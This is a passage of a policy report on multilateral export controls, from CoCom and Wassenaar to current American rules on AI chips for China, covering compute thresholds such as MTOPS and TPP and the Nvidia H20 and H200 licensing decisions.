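A member that wanted to sell a listed item could ask for an exception by showing that the item no longer mattered militarily or was unlikely to reach a military user. During the détente of the 1970s, members made thousands of these exceptions a year. In one American case, the Nixon administration let a company called Bryant Grinder sell the Soviets machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of their missiles. As the United States asked for more exceptions, the other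 members did too.

American aid helped to hold the system together at first. Western Europe and Japan relied on it to rebuild after the war, and the Battle Act of 1951 threatened to cut it off for any country that allowed controlled exports to the Soviet bloc. Bown argues that the early lists therefore reflected American interests. By the 1980s the allies had leading manufacturers of their own, and they suspected Washington of defining products so that the lists restricted European and Japanese exports but not American ones.

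### The pipeline dispute of 1982

In the early 1980s, West European companies had contracts to equip a pipeline that would bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. The Reagan administration disliked the project because it would earn Moscow hard currency and make European consumers dependent on Soviet gas. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan banned American companies from supplying the Soviet Union with oil and gas equipment. In June 1982 he extended the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies that used American licences, even if they had already signed contracts.

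CoCom had not agreed to any of this. European governments told their companies to ignore the embargo and deliver. In August Washington began denying American technology to companies that delivered, starting with French suppliers. Margaret Thatcher, normally Reagan's closest ally, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." The French foreign minister said this might be the beginning of the end of the Atlantic alliance. Reagan lifted the sanctions in November 1982. Lind and Mastanduno conclude that the embargo barely affected the Soviet Union, so the main damage was to relations within NATO.

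### The Toshiba-Kongsberg case

The best-known breach of CoCom's rules began in 1981, when a Soviet importer working with KGB agents approached Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba. The Soviets wanted large computer-controlled milling machines to shape submarine propellers. Toshiba Machine had turned down such requests before, but Lind and Mastanduno report that it agreed after learning that French companies were selling similar equipment. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, worked with Toshiba Machine on the computer controls.

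The machines got through licensing under false descriptions. Japan's trade ministry registered them as older models that CoCom did not cover, and Norway's trade ministry listed the Norwegian share of the order as spare parts for a civilian plant, according to Galeev and Sastry. The suppliers kept tuning the software at the Soviet site between 1982 and 1984. The new propellers were so quiet that NATO had trouble tracking the submarines.

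The sale became public in 1987. On 1 July, nine members of the US Congress smashed Toshiba stereos with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. Nearly a year later, Japanese courts fined Toshiba $15,000. By one estimate, developing new ways to track the submarines would cost the United States $8 billion.

Congress then imposed penalties of its own in the Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act of August 1988. For three years, Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg could not sell to the United States, and neither they nor Toshiba itself could do business with the US government. Bown adds that Congress had to weaken the sanctions because the American military depended on some of the companies' products, including Kongsberg's Penguin missiles. For future violations, the act allowed import bans and let the attorney general sue foreign companies for the cost of restoring American military preparedness.

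The investigations showed that the problem was much wider than two companies. Kongsberg had worked with toolmakers in France, West Germany, Italy and Britain since the early 1970s to sell potentially dangerous equipment to the Soviets, and few NATO members seemed to be enforcing their own laws. Bown also points out that the 1988 act could backfire, because harsher American penalties for selling listed products would make allies less willing to add new products to the list. The Berlin Wall fell the following year, so CoCom's members never found out how much this mattered.

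### What CoCom achieved

CoCom did not stop the Soviet Union from remaining a military rival of the West for four decades. It is fairer to judge the controls by whether they kept the West further ahead than it would otherwise have been. Maurice Mountain, who directed the US Defense Department's export-control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. Philip Hanson, in a 1981 study of Soviet purchases of Western technology, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities. Mountain was assessing his own programme, and the evidence does not support a conclusion much firmer than Hanson's.

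Other estimates focus on how much technology got through the controls. Using documents from a source inside the KGB, the Defense Department calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. These numbers are rough, since the department's starting figure is at least twice Mountain's for nearly the same date. The department was also pressing for tighter controls at the time, which gave it a reason to make the losses look large.

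CoCom's effect is hard to separate from that of the Soviet economy. Factory managers could miss their quotas if a new machine stopped production for a month. Galeev and Sastry found in Soviet archives that a truck plant, military factories, the state tourism company and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all pursue the same IBM computer. Marks gives export controls a critical role in winning the Cold War and recalls how far behind the West Russia looked to visitors after 1989, but they would have seen much the same thing if central planning had done most of the damage.

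Lind and Mastanduno conclude from this history that control lists grow, restricted goods get through, and partners quarrel. They expect all three problems to be worse with China.

### Lists grow

Civilian and military industry overlap, so officials who start by controlling weapons parts tend to go on to control the knowledge needed to make them. In 1976 the Bucy Report, a study for the Defense Department, recommended controlling design and manufacturing know-how as well as products. It even argued for controlling computers in ordinary commercial use, because they would improve the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" to exploit advanced technology. Presidents also tightened controls to punish Soviet conduct, such as the trial of a dissident or the invasion of Afghanistan. Congress was quick to publicise any Western product that turned up in Soviet hands, so officials preferred to restrict too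 much rather than too little. In the 1980s the Defense Department still insisted on restricting personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop.

The same pressures exist today, and the overlap between the civilian and military sectors may be greater. China's policy of military-civil fusion joins the two, and Chinese companies must give the Communist Party information when it asks. American controls began with individual companies such as Huawei and by October 2022 covered China's whole advanced chip industry. In December 2024 the Biden administration added high-bandwidth memory and 24 more types of chipmaking equipment to the controls.

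But CoCom's lists also shrank, from a near-total embargo in the early 1950s to a narrow one in the 1960s, which Lind and Mastanduno say worked reasonably well. Some of the recent American additions only extended controls to chips that companies had designed to fall just below the old limits. The Trump administration has also relaxed controls. It restricted Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and lifted the restriction by August, reportedly in return for easier access to Chinese minerals. Partners may find a list that changes with American trade talks harder to accept than one that only grows.

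### Goods leak

The KGB set up a department for acquiring Western technology in 1963, and by the early 1980s about a thousand of its agents worldwide were working on this. Around 60 were at the consulate near Silicon Valley and 100 at the embassy in Tokyo. The CIA's deputy director said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence services had obtained about 75% of the militarily significant Western technology the Soviet Union had.

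China can acquire technology in ways the Soviets could not. Its hackers can steal designs remotely, its companies can hire engineers from ASML or Applied Materials, and its developers have rented restricted chips from foreign cloud services. American officials told CSIS that a buyer can set up a shell company in days, while investigators may need years to expose it. Chinese companies are also much better than Soviet ones were at using the technology they get. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has no EUV machines but has made 7- and 5-nanometre chips with older DUV machines. Lind and Mastanduno suggest that scarcity may have sped up Chinese innovation, with DeepSeek as an example.

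This argument is stronger for knowledge and small goods than for large machines. A shoebox can hold a useful number of AI chips, which helps to explain how smugglers have got so many into China. An EUV machine is far too large to smuggle that way, and even a stolen one would need years of spare parts and maintenance. Quantity also matters more now. A Soviet missile designer could do a lot with one stolen computer, but a frontier AI developer needs tens of thousands of chips, and later replacements for them. Huawei's small output suggests that controls on machines and memory still hold China back a great deal, even though smuggled chips get through.

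### Partners quarrel

CoCom's members quarrelled even though they belonged to military alliances against the Soviet Union and their trade with the Warsaw Pact was at most 10% of their total trade. Today China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The Netherlands and Germany face no direct Chinese military threat, while South Korea and Taiwan fear both Chinese retaliation and being drawn into a war.

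The United States also has less to offer its allies than it did under CoCom. SAIS Observer's *From CoCom to Collapse* (2026) argues that CoCom held together more because of outside conditions than because of its design, and that those conditions have weakened. The American share of world output has fallen from nearly 40% in 1960 to under 26%, and 145 countries now trade more with China than with the United States. When China imposed sanctions on 40 Japanese companies in February 2026, leaders of the G7 and of the Quad (the United States, Japan, India and Australia) responded with statements of concern. When Japanese ministers consider tighter chip controls, they will remember how little help those companies got.

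The United States and its close partners still have one advantage they had in CoCom's time: they hold most of the relevant technology, at least in chipmaking equipment. Fewer governments therefore have to agree, though each has more to lose by agreeing.

### Wassenaar: a common list without common decisions

In 1996 CoCom's former members, Russia and other states founded the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods. Its founding text, the *Initial Elements* (1996), breaks with CoCom's purpose by stating that the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states". Members promise to control everything on a common list, which in practice means requiring an export licence, but each government alone decides whether to grant one. ASML's EUV machines are on the list, for example, but no member has to block their sale to China.

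Members also report licences they have refused. Suppose the Netherlands refuses to let a company sell a machine, and within three years Japan approves an essentially identical sale. Japan then has to tell the other members, preferably within 30 days and at the latest within 60, but it does not have to stop the sale. Any CoCom member could block another's sale of a listed product. Wassenaar members don't have that power, but any one of them can block a change to the list.

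Wassenaar's members meet each December in Vienna to revise the control list, and all 42 have to agree. The *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports that they updated entries for lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment and paragliders, and removed some temperature sensors and underwater lights. Since 2022 Russia has blocked several larger additions. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that the EU and a growing number of states have controlled the blocked items under their own laws, a practice sometimes called "Wassenaar minus one". The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) describes an EU update in September that added some advanced computing chips and equipment for inspecting EUV masks. The update was based partly on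 decisions by the full regimes and partly on extra commitments that EU members had accepted within Wassenaar.

Wassenaar's membership is another problem for AI compute, because Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates are not members. Members can also be slow. *Nonproliferation* (2002), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, found that about half of Wassenaar's members had reported refusals late. Some members of the main control regimes took up to a year to put agreed list changes into national law.

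In June 2026 Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI defended Wassenaar, arguing that its meetings had given governments a place to work out controls on semiconductors and quantum computers, which many of them then adopted separately. Non-members also copy the lists of the multilateral regimes, partly because those lists apply to all buyers and don't single out any country. The meetings and lists are useful, but mainly to governments that already want to control something and need a good definition of it. Proposals to replace Wassenaar have attracted little support, but American interest in it has weakened. In March 2025 the Commerce Department reportedly restricted its staff's travel to Wassenaar meetings.

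### Why the weapons regimes have done better

Three other informal supplier groups, which deal with nuclear, missile, and chemical and biological technology, have achieved more. They also work by consensus and have no legal force, but they give members more guidance on when to refuse a sale.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, founded after India's 1974 nuclear test, has 48 members. Since 1992 they have required most buyers of nuclear equipment to accept international inspection of all their nuclear facilities. The 35 members of the Missile Technology Control Regime apply a strong presumption of denial to exports of any missile or drone that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, according to Brockmann and Héau's *The multilateral export control regimes*. The Australia Group, which has 43 members, covers chemical and biological weapons. Since 2002 its rules have also required controls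 on unlisted goods that might contribute to a weapons programme.

GAO credited the missile regime with helping to end ballistic missile programmes in Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, South Africa and Taiwan. The Nuclear Suppliers Group helped persuade Argentina and Brazil to accept full inspections in return for more civilian nuclear cooperation. GAO warned that other policies also contributed to these results. The regimes have no way to punish a member. When Russia supplied nuclear fuel to India, which Washington considered a breach of Russia's commitments, the group had no direct way to stop it.

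These groups owe much of their success to a shared aim. Few suppliers want another country to get nerve gas or a nuclear bomb, and even rivals can agree on this. Russia belongs to the nuclear and missile groups, and China joined the nuclear one in the 2000s. Countries agree far less that China should have less computing power. Members of the nuclear group can also offer reactors to countries that accept inspections, while American chip controls set no comparable condition that China could meet to get the most advanced chips.

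A compute regime could come closer to this model by restricting a use that nearly everyone fears, such as designing biological weapons. It would then have a reason to include China. But its members would need a way to learn what a buyer was doing with its chips, because the same processors can help design a pathogen or a vaccine.

### The coalition against Russia

Western governments showed in 2022 that they could still act together quickly without a treaty or a new organisation. After Russia invaded Ukraine that February, the United States and 37 other governments, by Bown's count, restricted high-technology exports to Russia, each under its own laws. The group included the EU's members, Britain, Japan and South Korea, and was more than twice the size of CoCom.

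The United States, the EU, Britain and Japan later drew up a common list of high-priority goods. By 2024 it contained 50 customs codes, covering chips, radio components and other parts that investigators had found in Russian weapons or that Russia needed to make them. A shared list helps banks and exporters see which orders need closer checks, and lets customs officers in different countries search for the same goods.

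The coalition did not include every possible supplier or transit country, and goods continued to reach Russia indirectly. Each intermediary takes a margin and adds a delay. If a Russian factory has to pay twice as much for a chip, the same budget buys half as many, even if every order arrives. A fall in direct exports is weak evidence of damage on its own, so any estimate also has to include prices and sales through third countries.

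The EU has spent years trying to close the routes around its controls on Russia. It has imposed sanctions on Chinese companies that it accuses of supplying Russia's arms industry with weapons or dual-use goods, and in October 2026 it added 826 Russian companies and 743 individuals to its lists. According to the Council of the EU's *Russia's war of aggression against Ukraine* (2026), this was its largest set of listings since the war began. In November the Council restricted trade with another 15 Russian entities. These numbers measure European effort more than Russian losses, but they show that enforcement continues long after governments announce the first controls.

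Coordination has also proved fragile. SIPRI reports that Western arms embargoes on Russia became less aligned in 2025 because American policy changed. No treaty or standing body obliged the United States to keep its policy in line with Europe's. The coalition is also not an easy model for controls on China, because its members were reacting to the largest war in Europe since 1945 and China's computing power has produced no comparable shock.

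### Comparing the forms

| Form | Speed | Legitimacy | Coverage | Enforceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Slow to negotiate and amend | High, especially if parliaments ratify it | Potentially wide, but important suppliers can stay out | Legal duties, though often weak penalties |
| Consensus regime | Slow, since any member can block a change | High if it names no target | Wide, but without Taiwan or China in Wassenaar's case | Weak, since each government decides on its own licences |
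| Small plurilateral group | Fast if its members want the same thing | Lower, especially among excluded states | Narrow, but possibly enough for a concentrated industry | Moderate, through shared decisions and pressure from other members |
| Bilateral deals around one hub | Fast for a single deal, uneven across several | Low if the smaller partner appears to act under pressure | Depends on whom the hub can persuade | Strong where the hub has leverage, but only while it stays committed |

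The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 shows the limits of legal commitment. SIPRI reports that major arms suppliers have still not joined it and that many members fail to submit the reports it requires. Treaties make more sense for organisations that own and run something together, such as the physics laboratory CERN or the early satellite organisation Intelsat. A treaty on AI compute would also raise the question of Taiwan's status more sharply than a less formal agreement would. By the time enough parliaments had ratified a list of chips, most of those chips would be obsolete.

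Bilateral deals avoid long negotiations among many governments, and the United States has used them before, including with Japan on supercomputers. But partners' controls can take effect at different times. Washington announced its chip controls in October 2022 and reached a deal with Japan and the Netherlands the next year. In the meantime, Chinese companies stockpiled older DUV lithography machines, and some models didn't need a Dutch export license until September 2024. CoCom's decisions applied to all its members at once, which would have closed most of that gap.

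A small group of states looks best suited to controlling exports of chipmaking equipment, because so few countries make the critical machines. It is less suited to controlling AI chips, because they can pass through dozens of countries after the first sale. The states that make the equipment would still need help from Singapore, Malaysia and others to catch diverted chips.

### A "CoCom 2.0" for chipmaking equipment

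Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango* proposes a group of this kind, consisting of the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. The six would begin with common controls on chipmaking equipment and later extend them along the semiconductor supply chain. Wassenaar would continue alongside the new group. Common rules would prevent backfilling among the six, and companies would no longer have to work out which country's rules applied to a shipment.

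Two bills in the US Congress would give Washington ways to align partners' export controls with its own. The STRIDE Act would require the State Department to work with partners on common controls. Washington could add trade benefits, as in its trade agreement with Taiwan, which offers better access to the American market and obliges Taiwan to write the foreign direct product rule into its own regulations. The MATCH Act would give partners 150 days to match American controls on chipmaking equipment for China. If they failed to, the Commerce Department would have to apply American rules to their companies directly. Just Security compares the bill to the Battle Act, which threatened allies with the loss of American aid.

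The Dutch government objects strongly to the bill. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November 2026 that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it", according to *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. His immediate aim was to keep the bill out of the annual US defence act, where Congress was negotiating to include it. If it passes anyway, he said, the Netherlands will ask the American administration not to enforce it.

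The threat might still work. The Dutch criticised American restrictions in 2023, then introduced their own and have tightened them several times since (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). Washington also has more leverage than it had in the pipeline dispute, because almost every chip factory needs American tools or design software. But using that leverage gives foreign companies a reason to find other suppliers. After the United States tightened controls on satellite technology, American companies' share of the world satellite market fell from 63% in 1998 to 41% in 2005.

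Lind and Mastanduno oppose a new CoCom even if its members join freely. They expect a formal group to force governments to choose, or appear to choose, between the United States and China. South Korea might decline to join, and Washington would then have to punish an ally or accept a gap in the controls. They also fear that a permanent body would take on new purposes. Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein want their proposed group, which they call "CoCom's daughter", to deal with human rights and economic security as well as military technology. Just Security's plan is also broader than a military embargo, since it aims to stop China from dominating the market for the ordinary chips in cars and refrigerators. European governments may want help with that problem, but it is much harder to present as keeping weapons from an adversary.

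Supporters reply that common national controls would protect partners better than the present system. In April 2026 China gave itself the power to bar companies operating there from obeying foreign rules it considers improperly extraterritorial. ASML could therefore break Chinese law by following an American rule. If the Dutch adopted the same control themselves, Just Security argues, China would lose its legal ground for complaint. That may be legally correct, but Beijing has other ways to retaliate. It has restricted exports to Japan over the Japanese prime minister's remarks about Taiwan, though no American rule was involved.

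SIPRI is concerned that if governments openly use export controls to hold back a competitor, other countries may come to see the older regimes' controls on nuclear or missile technology the same way and cooperate less. A small group could reduce this risk by controlling only items with a clear military use and publishing its reasons. Bown recommends sharing intelligence too, so that Dutch and Japanese leaders can explain the controls to their own voters and challenge American officials who see threats that are not there.

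CoCom offers some precedent for including Taiwan. It was never a treaty, so its members could coordinate without much public ceremony, and a new group could meet as licensing agencies rather than as sovereign states. CoCom also shows how the United States could undermine such a group, because it helped to weaken CoCom by requesting so many of the system's thousands of exceptions. Before giving up a sale to China, a Dutch minister will want to know whether Washington could allow exports of a comparable American product in its next round of trade talks with Beijing.

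## Setting performance thresholds and keeping them up to date

States that agree to keep powerful chips from a rival must also agree on a performance threshold above which exporters need a licence, and on a way to change it as ordinary products improve. The United States and Japan faced the same problem with supercomputers from the 1980s onwards.

### The supercomputer agreement between the United States and Japan

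The American company Cray Research began selling supercomputers in the mid-1970s, and Japanese manufacturers caught up in the early 1980s. In 1984 the American and Japanese governments negotiated a plan to control sales to every country except themselves and Canada, according to Johnston's *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (1998). The plan needed only two members because no other country made the machines. It worked well at first because secret purchases were hard to arrange when supercomputers were huge, manufacturers sold very few of them, and buyers depended on the manufacturer's help for years. However, American companies complained that Japan enforced the guidelines less strictly than the United States did.

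The United States and Japan concluded a new round of talks in June 1991. The White House announced the result in *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Supercomputer Export Controls* (Fitzwater, 1991), which defined a supercomputer as any computer above 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Sales to friendly countries became simpler. Buyers in countries where there were concerns about weapons, such as those outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, had to accept strict safeguards, and the two governments would consult each other before each of these sales.

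The safeguards could be strict. *Between a Rock and a Hard-Drive* (Arquilla, 1996) explains that American technicians employed by the manufacturer typically ran the computer in a separate, secure building in the buyer's country, and the buyer received only the results.

Officials calculated MTOPS from a machine's design by adding up the operations its processors could complete each second if they never had to wait for data. Operations on shorter numbers counted for less, with a 64-bit operation counted in full and a 32-bit one as two-thirds. An exporter could do the same calculation from a specification sheet, but the result ignored how fast the processors could fetch data or exchange it with one another.

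### From 195 to 190,000 MTOPS

The supercomputer threshold in 1993 was 195 MTOPS, but some sources give it as 500, 1,500 or 2,000, mostly because they confuse announcements with rules in force. GAO found that the 195 threshold still applied in 1993 and rose to 1,500 in February 1994. Tech Insider's *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers* reported the Clinton administration's announcement in September 1993 that it would raise the threshold to 2,000. The 500 figure was a proposal to CoCom for a different threshold, below which companies could export ordinary computers freely.

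The reason for stopping at 1,500 is less clear. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) report in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* that Japan protested against the unilateral American decision and refused to go higher. Johnston attributes the limit to lobbying by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Both may have contributed.

In January 1996 the United States replaced the single line with four tiers of countries:

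| Tier | Examples | Limit without a licence, in MTOPS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia | None |
| 2 | South America, South Korea, South Africa | 10,000 |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq, North Korea | Sales generally refused |

The civilian limit for tier 3 rose to 12,300 in 1999. In October 2000 the government dropped the distinction between civilian and military buyers and set a single limit of 28,000. It raised that limit to 85,000 in 2001 and 190,000 in March 2002. In 2002 exporters could ship machines up to the limit to tier 3 under a conditional licence exception. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) then raised the general control level from 28,000 to 190,000, following a change Wassenaar's members had agreed a year earlier. Exporters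 no longer needed the exception for machines below that level, except for embargoed and sanctioned countries. Because both rules used the 190,000 figure, some accounts date it to December 2003.

The performance threshold rose from 195 in June 1991 to 190,000 in December 2003, a 974-fold increase, or a doubling about every 15 months. The first and last figures applied to slightly different things, but the limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 rose at about the same rate, from 7,000 to 190,000 in a little over six years.

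McLoughlin and Fergusson put the speed of most new desktop computers in 2004 at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS. That was 31 to 62 times the 195 MTOPS that defined a supercomputer in 1991. Under the 1996 rules, many of these desktops would have needed a licence for any buyer in China. If the governments had left the threshold at 195 MTOPS, their licensing officers would have spent their time reviewing applications for ordinary office computers.

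### How officials chose the number

The tiers drew on *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study for the US government. It looked for the lowest level of performance that governments could still control, and for military uses that needed more than that. A threshold makes sense only between that level and the performance those uses need. According to GAO, the study put the lowest controllable level at about 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS, because machines up to that speed were already on sale around the world.

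The computing power needed for military uses did not rise as fast as computer performance. Arquilla puts the sensors and image analysis for modern warfare at 1,000 to 8,000 MTOPS and the most advanced submarine detection at up to 20,000. By October 2000, the export limit for China was above all of these.

Other governments wanted to move sooner. In 1998 Wassenaar's members considered lifting controls on all computers below 4,000 MTOPS, double the existing level. According to *High Performance Computers*, a chapter in a US Commerce Department report, only the United States and Britain objected out of 33 members, though a later passage has the United States objecting alone. Wassenaar decides by consensus, so that was enough to block the change. Yet the chapter acknowledges that American controls were becoming less likely to work. In July 1999, Washington announced that it would let even military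 buyers in tier 3 have computers of up to 6,500 MTOPS without a licence.

American officials often set the threshold to fit a particular product. The 2002 increase reportedly followed the launch of Intel's Itanium processor. One Itanium chip scored 6,500 MTOPS, and a popular server with 32 of them scored 190,000, exactly the new limit. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that the president's report to Congress did not adequately justify the change. In earlier reviews, GAO had objected that officials looked at which computers were available but never worked out which military uses they were trying to prevent.

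The Commerce Department could reply that restricting exports of a computer that anyone can buy elsewhere only loses sales. That is a good reason to raise a threshold, but it does not show that the new threshold protects anything.

### Clustering

By the 1990s, buyers could also get around a threshold for single machines by connecting several smaller ones to get the same result. In February 1997, Russia's atomic energy minister announced that his ministry had obtained several computers from the American company Silicon Graphics for Chelyabinsk-70, a nuclear weapons laboratory. They ran at about 4,500 MTOPS, which was above the limit for military buyers but below the limit for civilian ones. The company said the Russians had told it the computers were for environmental science. Under the 1996 rules, the exporter judged for itself whether a buyer was civilian. Johnston points out that a Commerce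 Department handbook already listed the laboratory as a weapons facility.

GAO calculated that the laboratory could link the computers to reach 9,000 MTOPS and possibly 14,000, which would also exceed the civilian limit. In December 2000, GAO's *Export Controls* called the whole control system ineffective because a country of concern could cluster uncontrolled computers to exceed any limit. CSIS went further in 2001 and recommended abolishing the controls, arguing that no single measure could capture what a modern computer system could do.

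In December 2005, Wassenaar's members kept the controls but changed how they measured performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) made the same change in the United States. The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counted only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more. It multiplied that count by 0.9 for vector processors, the kind in purpose-built supercomputers, and by 0.3 for ordinary processors, which therefore counted for less toward the threshold.

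Measuring performance on 64-bit numbers suited weapons simulations, which need very precise numbers. Neural networks can train on 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so a chip can be excellent for AI but score poorly on a 64-bit measure. When the US government decided to restrict AI chips in 2022, it needed a different formula.

### Total processing performance

The American rules define total processing performance (TPP) as:

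TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the operation)

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is most of what a neural network does. The formula includes the 2 because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately, so an exporter can multiply the data sheet's figure for trillions of operations per second by the number of bits. If a chip can work at several levels of precision, the highest score counts. Manufacturers also advertise a faster speed for data that contain many zeros, but it doesn't count under the rules.

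Multiplying operations per second by bit length keeps a chip's total processing performance (TPP) roughly the same when its designers change the precision. The Nvidia H100 performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second or 1,979 trillion 8-bit ones, and its TPP is 15,832 in both cases.

The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only the parts made with advanced transistors. It partly addresses the clustering problem. Without it, a manufacturer could split one large chip into several small ones, each below the TPP limit, and the buyer could reconnect them.

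Since October 2023 a data-centre chip has needed a licence for China if it meets any of these tests:

- TPP of at least 4,800
- TPP of at least 2,400 and performance density of at least 1.6
- TPP of at least 1,600 and performance density of at least 3.2

The three Nvidia chips in the American debate all use silicon of the same size, 814 square millimetres:

| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
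|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3.35 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 4.8 |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4.0 |

The H100 and H200 have more than three times the TPP that triggers the first test. The H20 falls below the second test's TPP threshold by 32 points, or just over 1%, and its density of 2.9 is below the third test's threshold of 3.2.

The November 2026 rule on remote access sets a limit of 12 million TPP, which equals 758 H100s, a small installation for a frontier developer. The rule counts a whole site, which addresses clustering better than anything in the supercomputer rules, but officials then have to know who is using the site. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the limit and the method of adding up sites before the consultation closes on 19 January 2027.

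### Chips designed to fit under the line

Nvidia had modified chips to avoid export controls before it made the H20. The October 2022 rule applied only to chips that had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and a connection to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100 met both tests, with a TPP of 4,992 and a connection of exactly 600. The company slowed the connection to 400, left the computing power unchanged and sold the result in China as the A800. To make the H800, on which DeepSeek later trained its models, it slowed the H100's connection and again left the computing power unchanged.

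A year later BIS dropped the connection test and added performance density. The new tests did not cover memory speed, and Nvidia then designed the H20, which has faster memory than the H100 but about 15% of its computing power.

Memory speed matters because a chip has to read almost all of a language model's parameters from memory to produce each token, which is a word or part of one. A model with 70 billion parameters at one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes. An H100 can read it about 48 times a second and an H20 about 57 times, so the H20 could generate text about a fifth faster for a single user. In a busy service, many users share each reading of the model, and the H100's extra computing power matters more. The H100 is also far better for training. But developers increasingly use their chips to run models, and a control based on computing power alone missed much of what the H20 could do.

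In April 2025 the US government therefore told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, the bandwidth of its connections to other chips, or a combination of the two.

Nvidia's critics say that designing chips to fall just below an export threshold is evasion. The company could fairly answer that a published threshold defines what exporters may sell, and that it complied. An agency that wants to discourage such designs can review chips just below the threshold case by case, but exporters and partner governments then lose the certainty that a fixed number is supposed to provide.

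### The H20 and H200 decisions

The ban on the H20 lasted about three months. In July 2025, the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume sales (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). After a summit with Xi later that year, President Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. This was a much larger step, since the H200 has nearly seven times the H20's computing power.

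In January 2026 BIS began reviewing applications for such chips case by case instead of presuming refusal. The new policy covered chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes a second. The H200 is well below both limits. AMD's MI325X is only just below them, at about 20,900 and 6 terabytes a second, which suggests that officials again chose numbers with particular products in mind. Exporters also had to meet security conditions, and Chinese sales of a product could not exceed half of American sales. The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the chips also had to enter the United States first, where they incurred a 25% tariff.

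Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved licences to export 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to China. Companies had applied to send 3.4 million, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Tencent's share was 150,000 and Alibaba's 75,000. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said BIS head Jeffrey Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

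If all the approved chips were H200s, they would provide about 880,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had roughly 2 million at the end of 2025, so the licences could have added more than two-fifths to that total. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the records mark the chips as "Approved, not shipped". Kessler told Congress in July that exports so far had been minimal.

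Beijing was by then the main obstacle. It wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and it let in the first H200s only in August, approving imports case by case. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that ByteDance and Tencent had to keep most of their American-licensed allowance outside the mainland. Reuters reported in November that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and that about 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong.

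Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. This is hard to reconcile with the Hong Kong figure of 600,000 chips, because it works out to $4,000 per chip and an H200 sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Either Nvidia booked most of the revenue elsewhere or at another time, or the stock is smaller than Reuters' sources believed.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia’s Advanced-Chip Sales to China Face More Scrutiny in 2027* (2026) reports that members of Congress questioned Nvidia in private in early December about its H20 and H200 sales, and that Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, promised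 more questions in 2027. For now, Nvidia is not shipping the large number of chips that Washington has licensed, and Beijing mostly does not want them.

### Fixed, indexed and relative thresholds

A fixed threshold is easy to understand, and it becomes stricter over time because a rising share of new chips exceeds it. This helps a group that wants to widen its lead. The danger is that ordinary products eventually exceed it too, as desktops did, and each revision gives companies a chance to lobby for a larger increase.

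An indexed threshold would rise by a formula, so companies could plan for it and would have less to lobby about. But a formula that suits one purpose can defeat another. Suppose the 4,800 limit of October 2022 had doubled every 15 months, like the supercomputer limit. By December 2026 it would be about 48,000, and Nvidia could sell China both the H200 and the newer B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000, without a licence. The supercomputer rules aimed to prevent particular military uses, so regulators could let the limit rise once it exceeded the computing power those uses needed. The same formula could defeat the purpose of chip controls, which aim to keep China behind a moving frontier.

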